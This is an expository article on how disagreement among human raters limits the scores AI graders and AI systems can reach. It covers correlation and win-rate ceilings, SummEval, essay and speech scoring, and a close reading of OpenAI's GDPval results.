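Because the committees came from the same pool of reviewers, the experiments measure the combined effect of every cause of disagreement. The committees' chairs gave some clues about the causes when the organizers showed them the other committee's reviews. In 48% of responses, they said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement, in 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. They described disputes over how much a contribution was worth and cases where one committee had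 noticed an incorrect proof or close earlier work that the other had missed. But the organizers had feedback on only 99 of the 203 split decisions, and from both committees on only 18.

Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 review scores from 2014 to estimate the size of each component. The quality on which reviewers agreed had a variance of 1.28, differences in leniency had a variance of 0.24, and everything else had a variance of 1.27. They conclude that, after correction for leniency, about half of the variation in scores is subjective opinion. That may overstate the role of opinion, because the 1.27 also includes mistakes, such as missing a flaw in a proof, and any occasion noise, which they could not measure separately because no reviewer scored the same paper twice.

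### Two panels, the same summaries

In the 2021 experiment, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions on 24 papers. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) found a much larger gap between panels rating 1,600 AI summaries, which 16 systems had produced from the same 100 news articles. A panel of three experts who had written papers on summarization and a panel of five crowd raters scored every summary under the same instructions, from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

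The crowd raters' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49, while the experts' was only 0.41 at first. The experts then rechecked scores that were more than two points from a colleague's, this time with their colleagues' scores visible, and their alpha rose to 0.71. Fabbri and colleagues encouraged the experts to stay critical, but admit that this procedure could have pulled scores towards the average. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites earlier studies of grant panels in which discussion reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable. The rise to 0.71 therefore isn't good evidence that the experts became more accurate, and comparing 0.71 with the crowd's alpha isn't fair because the crowd rated only once.

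Fabbri and colleagues averaged the scores from a panel of experts and a panel of crowd workers, and found almost no correlation between the two sets of averages. One summary about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover was factually correct but contained the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for factual consistency and 1.7 for fluency. The crowd workers rated its factual consistency much lower, at 3.2, and its fluency higher, at 2.8.

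Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed these data with an AI judge, a version of the language model Qwen2.5. The judge's scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on which quality it was rating, but with the crowd's average at only 0.03 to 0.07. An evaluator could therefore rate the same judge as fairly good or useless, depending on which panel they chose for comparison.

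The crowd's scores were not random, since one crowd rater's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. A weak judge model can't explain the gap either, because the experts' average predicted the crowd's scores just as poorly. Making the judge model 64 times larger raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd stayed near zero.

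Narayanan found that the system that wrote the summary explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' scores, but only about 1% in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The source article explained 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowd's scores, compared with about 6% by chance. The crowd's scores were therefore no use for ranking the 16 systems, which is the main purpose of such a test.

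This leaves most of the crowd's agreement unexplained, since the raters also agreed about differences between summaries of the same article. A clerical error may have matched the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of each article. The five raters would still agree with each other, but their scores would have almost no connection to the systems or to the experts' scores. This is speculative, and the error would have to be in the original data, because Fabbri and colleagues found the same lack of correlation. But Narayanan's checks, which confirmed the number of ratings and reproduced the published alpha, would not have detected it.

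Even without such an error, SummEval is one dataset, and its panels differed in size and procedure as well as expertise. Narayanan found no cause for the divergence and warns against concluding that crowd raters do poor work. Of 13 datasets Narayanan examined, only SummEval had the separate ratings needed for this analysis, so it is unclear how common such gaps are.

### Reliable scores can measure the wrong thing

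Reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects consistent differences between items rather than rater error. Narayanan estimates that the panel's average coherence score had a reliability of 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd, both of which would usually count as good. Validity is whether a score measures the quality the evaluator says it measures. At most one of the panels can have measured coherence well, because two good measures of the same quality would be correlated. The experts are more likely to have done so, since their scores differed between systems and reflected visible faults, but reliability alone is no reason to prefer them.

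Evaluators still need reliable ratings. Hesselberg and colleagues compare reviewers to a thermometer, which nobody should trust if two readings taken moments apart differ by 3°C, whatever the reason. But reliable ratings can still measure the wrong thing, as in the earlier example of lawyers who grade memos only by length.

Cortes and Lawrence tested the validity of the 2014 review scores by checking whether they predicted later citations. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is not statistically significant. Scores did predict citations for the rejected papers that could be traced to other publications, so Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to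 detect.

### Is disagreement error or information?

Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that if two doctors give different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong. On this view, disagreement between professionals is usually a fault, and organizations should reduce it.

Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that researchers too often discard useful information when they treat differences between labels as noise. Plank prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all be right. For example, if someone is asked whether everything is OK and replies, "I'm just mad at my agent," some people will take this as a yes and others as a no. A single correct label would hide that ambiguity. Plank accepts that some differences are mistakes, such as lapses of attention, and that separating these from real variation is an unsolved problem.

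The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Kahneman and colleagues define noise as *unwanted* variability. A patient's condition is a fact that doctors can get wrong, but there may be no correct answer when a client chooses between a blunt memo and a cautious one. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly treats slips and unclear guidelines as noise, and differences that come from beliefs or experience as signal. The distinction is hard to apply because a single task can involve both. A lawyer may miss the termination clause, which is a mistake, and also prefer cautious advice, which is defensible.

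*VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a practical way to separate errors from genuine disagreement. Four people labelled pairs of sentences, for instance by whether one contradicted the other, and wrote down their reasons. They later reviewed all the labels and reasons, including their own. The researchers counted a label as an error only if the people who chose it later rejected every reason they had given for it. A law firm could do the same with its lawyers' scores. But people may defend a mistake, and the NeurIPS chairs rarely conceded that the other committee was right, so this method probably misses some errors.

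The meaning of an average score depends on whether raters disagree because of mistakes or preferences. If two lawyers give a memo 9 and 3 because each made a mistake, the average of 6 may be more accurate than either score. If they gave those scores because the first likes blunt advice and the second doesn't, the average describes neither opinion.

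## How far does disagreement limit a score?

In the simplest case, raters disagree only because they make mistakes. Suppose every memo has a true quality score, and each lawyer's score is that number plus a random error. Averaging the panel's scores cancels only some of the error, so even a system that gave every memo its true quality score would not match the panel perfectly. The agreement ceiling is the highest score a perfect system could get against imperfect human labels.

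How to calculate the ceiling depends on whether the AI scores work or produces it. Evaluators usually correlate the scores from an AI grader, such as an automatic essay grader or an AI judge, with the panel's average. When the AI produces the work, they often report a win rate.

### The ceiling on a correlation

Write σT² for the variance in the memos' true quality and σε² for the variance of one lawyer's errors. The reliability of a single lawyer's scores is then

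ρ₁ = σT² / (σT² + σε²)

If k lawyers score every memo and their errors are independent, the average of their errors has a variance of only σε²/k. The reliability of the panel's average is therefore

ρₖ = σT² / (σT² + σε²/k) = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. If one lawyer's scores have a reliability of 0.50, the average of three lawyers has a reliability of 0.75.

Now take a system whose scores equal the true quality. The lawyers' errors are unrelated to true quality, so the covariance between the system's scores and the panel's average is just σT². Dividing this by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

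r = σT² / (σT × √(σT² + σε²/k)) = √ρₖ

With three lawyers, the perfect system's correlation is √0.75, or 0.87. The table shows the ceiling for other panels.

| Reliability of one rater | 1 rater | 3 raters | 10 raters | 80 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

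The quality of the raters can therefore change a system's score even when the system stays the same. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, using 10,000 simulated exam responses whose true scores they knew. One automatic scorer correlated at 0.69 with the average of two raters who agreed poorly, and at 0.86 with the average of two who agreed well. Its correlation with the true scores was about 0.91.

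### Why one rater is easy to beat

Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used scores from an unusually large panel of about 80 trained raters. They had scored 140 recordings of people speaking English, nearly all learners, on ten criteria such as fluency and logicality. For fluency, a single rater's reliability was 0.37 and the reliability of the panel's average was 0.98, which puts the ceiling at 0.99.

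Uehara's automatic scorer combines a formula, based mostly on pauses and speed, with a language model's judgement of the transcript. On 130 recordings, its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the panel's average for fluency. Individual raters had an average correlation of 0.62, and the scorer did better than 81% of them.

This sounds more impressive than it is, because each rater's scores contain that rater's own errors, while the panel's average contains almost none. A rater with a reliability of ρ₁ should correlate with the average of k other raters at

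r = √(ρ₁ × ρₖ)

which is 0.60 here, close to the observed 0.62. A system only needs smaller errors than one person's to beat this figure. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three typical raters would correlate with the panel at about 0.79, and the average of four at 0.83. The scorer is therefore roughly as good as three or four people at predicting the panel, which is useful, but well short of 80. Uehara also cautions that the result doesn't mean the scorer matches the whole panel.

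Some weak raters also pull down the average of 0.62. The median rater reached 0.73 and the best reached 0.88.

Without the language model, the formula reached 0.76, so it also beat the median rater. It uses five measurements, four about pauses and speed and the fifth about how confidently speech-recognition software identified the words. This seems a reasonable way to measure fluency. But the formula also correlated at 0.69 with the panel's scores for logicality, although it uses no information about the speaker's argument. The average rater did no better than 0.62 on any of the ten criteria. The formula probably correlated with logicality because fluent learners tended to get high marks for everything. After Uehara controlled for the overall score, the correlation became slightly negative.

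Uehara concludes that the scorer is at least as trustworthy as a single trained human. The logicality result is a reason to doubt this kind of inference, because a system can agree with a panel more closely than most of the panel's members do without measuring the quality it is meant to score.

### Two ceilings for essay scoring

Most tests have far fewer than 80 raters. Essay-scoring benchmarks typically have two, and researchers have often treated the agreement between those two as the most a system could achieve. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026), Uto shows that this limit is too low and derives two better ones from the formulas above. The theoretical ceiling, √ρₖ, applies to a system that knows every essay's true score. The human-like ceiling, √(ρ₁ × ρₖ), applies to a system that makes errors as large as one rater's.

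Uto calculated both for two sets of essays: ASAP, which covers eight topics, and ELLIPSE, which was written by English learners. The table gives averages in quadratic weighted kappa, which is close to the correlation when two sets of scores have the same mean and spread.

| | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical ceiling | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Human-like ceiling | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Agreement between the two raters | 0.754 | 0.501 |
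| Standard scoring model (BERT) | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger scoring model | 0.817 | 0.685 |

In ELLIPSE, one rater's reliability is about 0.50, so the average of two raters has a reliability of 0.67. The two ceilings are therefore 0.82, the square root of 0.67, and 0.58, the square root of 0.50 × 0.67. Agreement between the raters is lower than either ceiling because each rater's scores contain one person's full error, while a system's scores are compared with an average in which some of the error has cancelled.

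On ELLIPSE, the standard model's scores agreed more closely with the raters' average than the raters' scores agreed with each other, but they did not reach the human-like ceiling. The stronger model passed that ceiling and still had room to improve. These comparisons are approximate because the stronger models' results come from slightly different set-ups.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same thing for yes-or-no labels. They simulated two people who labelled cases at random, with identical probabilities, and trained a simple model on their labels. The two people's kappa with each other was 0.16, but the model's kappa with each of them averaged 0.35. The model did better because it always chose the more likely label, while the people sometimes chose the less likely one. So an AI that agrees with experts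 more than they agree with each other may only be more consistent than they are.

A fair human reference is a held-out rater, whose scores evaluators compare with the pooled label of the remaining raters. If the label included the rater's own scores, the rater would partly be agreeing with themselves. With two raters as unreliable as those in ELLIPSE, each rater's correlation with the pooled label would then be 0.87, which is higher than the perfect system's 0.82. Evaluators should also compare the AI with the same remaining raters, because removing someone from a small panel makes its average noisier. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) estimates a held-out rater's typical correlation separately from the ceiling for an ideal model, which helps readers avoid confusing the two.

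### Is a low score the raters' fault?

The formulas so far assume that every item has the same number of ratings and the same amount of noise. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, drops both assumptions. For each item, Cumlin takes the variance of its ratings and divides it by the number of ratings, which estimates the error in that item's average. If N is the mean of these estimates and V is the variance of the items' averages, the ceiling is

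√((V − N) / V)

If V is 1 and N is 0.25, the ceiling is 0.87. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

To check the method, Cumlin split the raters in each of four datasets into two halves. The square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between the two halves' average ratings. For three datasets, the predicted correlation was within 0.01 of the observed one. For the fourth, a set of speech recordings, the predicted correlation was 0.26 and the observed correlation was 0.30.

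Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, derive an equivalent limit and apply it to 18 tests in which people rated speech, images or video. In their data, the limit is about 0.86 for a test with an average of 3.5 ratings per recording and 0.99 for one with 28. Many published tests don't report how much the ratings of each item vary, so they also offer ways to estimate the limit without this information.

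Comparing a score with its ceiling can help an evaluator judge whether a low score comes from the system or from unreliable ratings. Cumlin tested DNSMOS Pro, a model that predicts how people will rate the quality of recorded speech. On the full set of 2,500 clips, its correlation with human ratings was 0.87 and the ceiling was 0.95. On clips with bursts of distortion, its correlation was 0.39 and the ceiling was 0.70. Less reliable ratings explain part of the drop, but the model also reached just 56% of the ceiling on those clips, compared with 92% on the full set, so it probably predicts ratings poorly for that kind of distortion.

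Noisy ratings explained even less of the shortfall in two other tests. *IndicQE-APE* (2026) evaluates systems that predict how people will score translations involving Indian languages. On one difficult group of sentences, the average human score had a reliability of 0.534, so a perfect system could have reached a correlation of 0.73, but the systems reached 0.23. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a single person's rating of how safe a place looked had a reliability of only 0.14. Averaging the ratings raised the highest achievable correlation to 0.74, but the model reached 0.26. Better ratings would have raised both results a little, but most of each gap was due to the systems.

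Sometimes there is no usable ceiling. In another group of sentences in *IndicQE-APE*, ratings of the same sentence differed more than the average ratings of different sentences did, so the estimated reliability was negative. A low correlation on such data can't show how good the system is.

Evaluators can also correct a score by dividing the correlation by its ceiling, which estimates the system's correlation with the true scores. Loukina and colleagues recommend a related correction for squared error. In their simulation, one scorer explained 80% of the variance in the true scores. Depending on the raters, the uncorrected estimates ranged from 43% to 71%, and the corrected ones from 76% to 82%. But the correction needs a lot of data. They advise having two raters score at least 1,000 responses. When they tried 100 responses with poor raters, some estimates were around 160%, even though the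 true value can't exceed 100%.

An AI can have random errors of its own, for example if its scores change when a developer retrains it. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) measures how closely ten versions of a model agree and lowers the ceiling on the score to account for their disagreement.

### The ceiling on a win rate

The law firm now asks a lawyer to compare an AI's memo with a colleague's on many client questions. Suppose one memo is truly better each time, the lawyer has to choose one, and the lawyer independently picks the wrong one with probability e. If the AI's memo is truly better in a share p of the comparisons, it wins in two ways. Either its memo is better and the lawyer is right, or its memo is worse and the lawyer is wrong:

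observed win rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

An AI whose memo is always better therefore has a win rate of only 1 − e.

The firm can't observe e directly, but under these assumptions it can calculate it from how often two lawyers agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If the lawyers agree on 71% of comparisons, e is about 0.18. The table shows what this does to the AI's win rate.

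| True win rate | Observed win rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 70% | 63% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 90% | 76% |
| 100% | 82% |

Errors pull win rates towards 50%, so the gap between two systems looks smaller than it is. They don't change which side is ahead, and a true win rate of 50% stays the same, but small leads become harder to detect. If the AI's memo is truly better 55% of the time, the firm would need about 400 comparisons with perfect lawyers for this lead to be twice its standard error. With an e of 0.18, the expected win rate is only 53.2%, and the firm would need about 950. Near parity, the number of comparisons needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², which is about 2.4 here.

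Using more lawyers for each comparison raises the ceiling. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two of them are, which has a probability of

3e²(1 − e) + e³

or about 8%. An AI that is always better would then win about 92% of comparisons instead of 82%.

Graders may also make one kind of error more often than another. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general formula:

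observed rate = q₁p + (1 − q₀)(1 − p)

Here q₁ is the chance that the grader says yes when the true answer is yes, and q₀ is the chance that it says no when the true answer is no. The win-rate formula is the special case where both equal 1 − e.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this formula to correct its results. An AI judge decided whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. Its q₁ was 87.1% and its q₀ was 96.8%. At these rates, if the judge labels 5% of pairs similar, the true share is about 2%, while an observed 20% needs almost no correction. The errors pull results towards 20% here, so noise doesn't always pull a percentage towards 50%.

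### Other explanations for 71% agreement

The 82% ceiling depends on the assumption that every lawyer makes independent errors at the same rate on every comparison. Other patterns also produce 71% agreement. The table shows the AI's win rate in four cases. In the first three, the AI's memo is truly better every time. In the last, neither memo is truly better, and 82% of lawyers prefer the AI's style on every question.

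| Why lawyers agree on 71% of comparisons | One lawyer | Majority of three | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has an 18% chance of error on every comparison | 82% | 92% | 100% |
| They always see the better memo in 42% of comparisons and guess in the rest | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| They all make the same mistake in 10% of comparisons, and err independently about 20% of the time in the rest | 72% | 80% | 90% |
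| 82% prefer the AI's style and 18% prefer the colleague's | 82% | 92% | 100% |

In the second case, errors vary by item. Adding more lawyers doesn't help, because when lawyers are guessing, their majority vote is also a guess. An evaluator who assumed the same error rate on every item would expect an AI that is always better to win 82% of the time. If it won only 71%, the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it was often worse.

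*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows with real data how much this can matter. Five radiologists labelled 500 chest X-rays. The study took their majority vote as the correct answer, then tested three other radiologists and several AI models against it. One task was to say whether the image showed a medical device, such as a tube or pacemaker. When the five were unanimous, the other radiologists were right 98% of the time and Google's Gemini 3 was right 72% of the time. When the five split three to two, the figures were 67% and 62%. The gap shrank from 26 percentage points to 5, although only 50 images were in the disputed group.

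Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low rater agreement. This is good advice for tests with several raters per item, because a test full of disputed items can make a weak system look as good as an expert. But the items all raters agree on are often the easy ones, so a high score on them doesn't show that a system can handle the difficult cases people want expert help with.

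Shared errors, the third case, are harder to detect because they increase agreement. If all the lawyers are impressed by the same confident but incorrect memo, their shared mistake raises the agreement rate. Correlation ceilings have the same problem. Uto warns that when raters share a bias, the true ceiling may be lower than the calculated one, because averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone makes. A system could also score well by learning the bias. For SummEval's crowd raters, whose averages barely correlated with the experts', the reliability of 0.83 for coherence implies a ceiling of 0.91, but this limits how well a score can predict the crowd's opinion, not how well it can measure coherence.

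The last case produces the same numbers as the first, so no calculation based on these agreement and win rates can distinguish them. If the 18% are mistakes, correcting the win rate from 82% to 100% is appropriate. If they reflect a minority's taste, the correction removes that minority's preference from the score, as a majority vote would. Plank warns about this kind of loss. Before applying the win-rate formula to a real test such as GDPval, an evaluator would therefore need evidence about why its graders disagreed.

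### Judging one memo and ranking two systems

Raters who are too unreliable to judge single pieces of work may still be able to rank the systems that produced them. In *DNSMOS* (2020), which introduced an earlier version of the speech-quality model, two rounds of crowd ratings of the same audio clips had a correlation of only about 0.5. Averaging the scores over groups of clips, such as all those processed by the same noise-removal system, raised the correlation above 0.9. Even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5, with the ratings of single clips. The model's correlation of 0.93 was for the average scores of whole systems, where the ceiling is much higher.

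Averaging over items works for the same reason as averaging over raters. Suppose two AI systems answer the same 100 client questions, one system's memos are truly 0.3 points better, and a lawyer's random error on each memo is about 1 point. On any single question, the error in the difference between the two scores is about 1.4 points, which hides the advantage. Averaged over 100 questions, the error falls to 0.14 points, so the firm could probably tell which system is better, even if it couldn't trust the lawyer's score for any one memo.

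More comparisons also help rank systems by win rate, although they don't raise the ceiling. With an e of 0.18, the ceiling is 82%, and systems with true win rates of 90% and 95% would have observed rates of about 76% and 79%. With enough comparisons, the firm could still tell them apart.

Ranking systems reliably requires evaluating them against the same raters, or against raters assigned at random. When Loukina and colleagues evaluated 25 simulated systems against one pair of raters, the ranking was correct. When they evaluated each system against a different pair, with pairs of varying quality, standard measures could no longer reliably separate mediocre systems from nearly perfect ones.

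More items also don't remove a rater's preference for one system. If a lawyer likes how one AI writes, this will affect the score of every memo it produces. Suppose such preferences differ between lawyers by about 0.6 points. A panel of three would then leave an uncertainty of about 0.35 points in the comparison, whether the firm used 100 questions or 10,000. This is larger than the 0.3-point advantage. More lawyers would reduce this uncertainty only if their preferences differed.

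## What does GDPval show about AI matching professionals?

OpenAI's GDPval runs an experiment like the law firm's across much of the economy. Experts compare an AI's work with a professional's on the same task, and the headline score is the share of comparisons in which the AI wins or ties. The best reported score rose from 47.6% in 2025 to 84.9% in April 2026. But graders in the original study agreed only about 71% of the time. Under the simplest assumptions, that much disagreement limits even a perfect AI to a win rate of 82%, so the 84.9% score needs an explanation.

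### How the test works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. They are the mainly computer-based occupations in those sectors that earn the most in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work, which serves as the human baseline. Tasks take an expert seven hours on average. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an Epoch AI review of three such benchmarks, describes one GDPval task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote for a prospective client.

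The scores in the 2025 paper come from a public subset of 220 tasks, five for each occupation. Graders from the relevant occupation read the request and the files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and explained their choices. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For the main results, three graders compared each of a model's three attempts at a task with the professional's version, giving nine verdicts per task and 1,980 per model.

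These 1,980 verdicts carry less information than verdicts on 1,980 separate tasks would, because the nine verdicts on each task involve the same request and the same human work. For a score near 50%, the standard error is somewhere between about 1.1 percentage points, its value if the nine verdicts were unrelated, and 3.4 points, its value if they were always identical.

The comparisons were also not completely blind. The researchers removed the models' names from the files but did not change the writing style, which was sometimes recognizable. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. These clues could have affected the grades of anyone with an opinion about AI work, and the paper has no estimate of how often this happened.

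### How often did the graders agree?

GDPval scores a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the AI's work, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same work, with verdicts H₁ and H₂,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

GDPval scores the agreement between two graders as 1 if they give the same verdict, 0.5 if one prefers a side and the other calls a tie, and 0 if they prefer opposite sides. Human agreement averaged 70.8% over all pairs of graders. This is higher than the share of cases in which two experts gave the same verdict, because the average includes the half credit for ties.

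Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Suppose graders prefer the AI's work in 40% of comparisons, call a tie in 8% and prefer the professional's in 52%. These figures are only illustrative, but they put wins and ties together at 48%, close to the best model's result in 2025. Two people who gave verdicts at random with these frequencies would prefer opposite sides 41.6% of the time (2 × 0.40 × 0.52). In another 14.7% of cases, exactly one of them would call a tie (2 × 0.08 × 0.92). The average gap between their verdicts is therefore 0.416 + 0.147/2, or 0.49, and chance agreement is 51%. The corrected figure is

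(0.708 − 0.510) / (1 − 0.510) = 0.40

This is a weighted kappa with linear weights. Patwardhan and colleagues say they avoided kappa and Krippendorff's alpha because their verdicts are ordered, but weighted kappa and alpha can both handle ordered verdicts.

The corrected figure of 0.40 is probably too high. The 70.8% agreement rate is an average over several models, including weak ones, and chance agreement is higher for a weak model because graders nearly always prefer the professional's work. GPT-4o, for example, had a win rate of 12.5%. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked its work at random 12.5% of the time would agree 78% of the time. GDPval reports that agreement was highest for the less capable models, so it was presumably below 70.8% for the best ones, where chance agreement is about 51%. The corrected figure is therefore likely to be below 0.40 for both the weak models and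 the best ones.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time. The paper describes this as only 5% below the agreement between humans. But individual human verdicts are noisy, so the gap in accuracy may be larger than the gap in agreement. Under the simple model in the previous section, each expert is wrong 18% of the time, and an automated grader with 65.7% agreement would be wrong about 26% of the time.

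The comparison also leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the automated grader could not grade reliably, for example because they required internet access. The grader agreed less with humans on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to the tendency of AI judges to favour their own output. They recommend human experts as the main method and do not consider the grader a full substitute.

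### Regrading GPT-5's losses

To find out how serious GPT-5's failures were, the researchers asked other experts in the same occupations to classify GPT-5 work that had lost to the professional's. The experts rated the work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, in about 3% of cases and bad in roughly another 26%. Their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", which they gave in almost half of cases. In the remaining 23%, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's work.

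These reversals can't simply be added to GPT-5's score, because nobody regraded its wins. GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons and, ignoring ties, lost the other 61%. Reversing 23% of those losses would turn 14% of all comparisons into wins and raise its win rate to 53%. However, if the second group of experts had judged every comparison and also preferred GPT-5 in 39% of them, they would have reversed as many wins as losses, or 14 of every 39 wins (36%).

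The two groups would then have disagreed on 28% of comparisons, close to the 29% in the main study. Ordinary disagreement between graders would therefore produce about this many reversals, as Patwardhan and colleagues also suggest, so they don't show that the first graders were unfair to GPT-5. Judging by the wording of the rating options, the second experts seem to have known which work was the AI's and that it had already lost, which may have made them less willing to reverse the verdict.

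The regrading is more useful for measuring how bad the losses were, because a win rate counts a slightly weaker memo and a dangerous one as the same loss. About half of GPT-5's losing work was good enough to use, while a small share could have done real damage.

### From 47.6% to 84.9%

The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. The paper describes this as matching or beating experts in "just over half the tasks", although 47.6% is slightly under half. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reported 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) listed six models in April, and GPT-5.5 had the highest score.

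| Model | Date of report | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | February 2026 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | April 2026 | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

The rise since 2025 is far too large to be sampling error, but the differences among the top scores could be. GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 by 1.9 percentage points, or about four tasks out of 220. Both Pro models scored below the standard versions, even though OpenAI offers GPT-5.5 Pro for harder questions and more accurate work. If OpenAI again used 220 tasks, the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues would be about 0.9 for the five highest scores in April, which means the test could barely separate them.

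The ranking also depends on ties. Brand and Burnham give separate figures for two versions of GPT-5.2, one of which is the standard model at its "xhigh" reasoning setting.

| | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 60% | 50% |
| Ties | 14% | 21% |
| Losses | 26% | 29% |
| Score if a tie counts as half a win | 67% | 60.5% |
| Score for wins or ties | 74% | 71% |

GPT-5.2 Pro leads by ten points when only outright wins count, but by three when ties count as wins. Epoch AI shows the outright win rate by default on its GDPval page. Brand and Burnham prefer to count ties as wins, because some tasks may leave little room to improve on the professional's work, so even a good AI could at best tie.

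This choice also changes the score at which an AI equals the professional. If graders call 14% of comparisons ties and the AI wins half of the rest, it wins or ties 57% of the time. With 21% ties, the figure is 60.5%. An AI that wins or ties 50% of the time therefore still loses more often than it wins. Both versions of GPT-5.2 were past the point of equality, since they won far more often than they lost.

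OpenAI has tested at least one newer model since April. *The demand for frontier intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026), published in December, links larger gains on GDPval to faster growth in businesses' use of OpenAI's most capable models. Across 19 kinds of department, the correlation between GPT-5.6's gains and growth in use was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so this is weak evidence that GDPval predicts what businesses find useful. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September, as EconoTimes pointed out in an October 2026 article.

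### Is 71% agreement a ceiling?

The 71% measures how often graders agree with each other, so it doesn't limit how often they can prefer an AI's work to a professional's. If every grader preferred the AI's work on every task, both its win rate and the graders' agreement would be 100%.

A high score raises the minimum rate at which graders can agree. If ties count as wins and OpenAI assigns graders at random, an AI that succeeds in 84.9% of verdicts guarantees that two graders of the same work agree at least 74% of the time on average (0.849² + 0.151²), even if their verdicts are unrelated to the work's quality. At 47.6%, the minimum is only 50%. This measure is simpler than GDPval's, which gives half credit, but it shows why an agreement figure from 2025 may not apply to the models of 2026.

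The 82% limit comes from the win-rate formula in the previous section. That formula assumes that graders always pick a winner and are equally likely to be wrong in every comparison, but neither assumption holds in GDPval.

GDPval's graders can call a tie, and the headline score counts ties as successes. In April, OpenAI did not report GPT-5.5's wins and ties separately. If 14% of its comparisons were ties, as for GPT-5.2 Pro, it won 70.9% outright and lost 15.1%. It would then have won 82% of the comparisons that had a winner, almost exactly the supposed limit. With 21% ties, it would have won 81% of them.

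The error rate also depends on how much the two pieces of work differ in quality. Suppose a grader's impression of that difference is off by a random amount that follows a bell curve. The table shows how the error rate changes as the true difference grows.

| True difference in quality | Graders who prefer the better work | Agreement between two graders |
|---|---|---|
| Half the typical error | 69% | 57% |
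| Equal to the typical error | 84% | 73% |
| Twice the typical error | 98% | 96% |

How often human graders agreed in the original study depended on how much the work of 2025 models and professionals differed in quality. The limit will be higher than 82% for GPT-5.5 if its work is much better than the professional's on many tasks, because graders will make fewer mistakes, and lower if the two are usually close. No one can calculate the new limit unless OpenAI publishes new agreement figures.

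The number of graders also affects the limit if a majority vote decides each comparison, but not if the evaluator averages the separate verdicts, as the 2025 paper appears to do. Brand and Burnham point out that nobody has stated how many judges graded the later models, so readers can't tell whether the method stayed the same as the scores rose.

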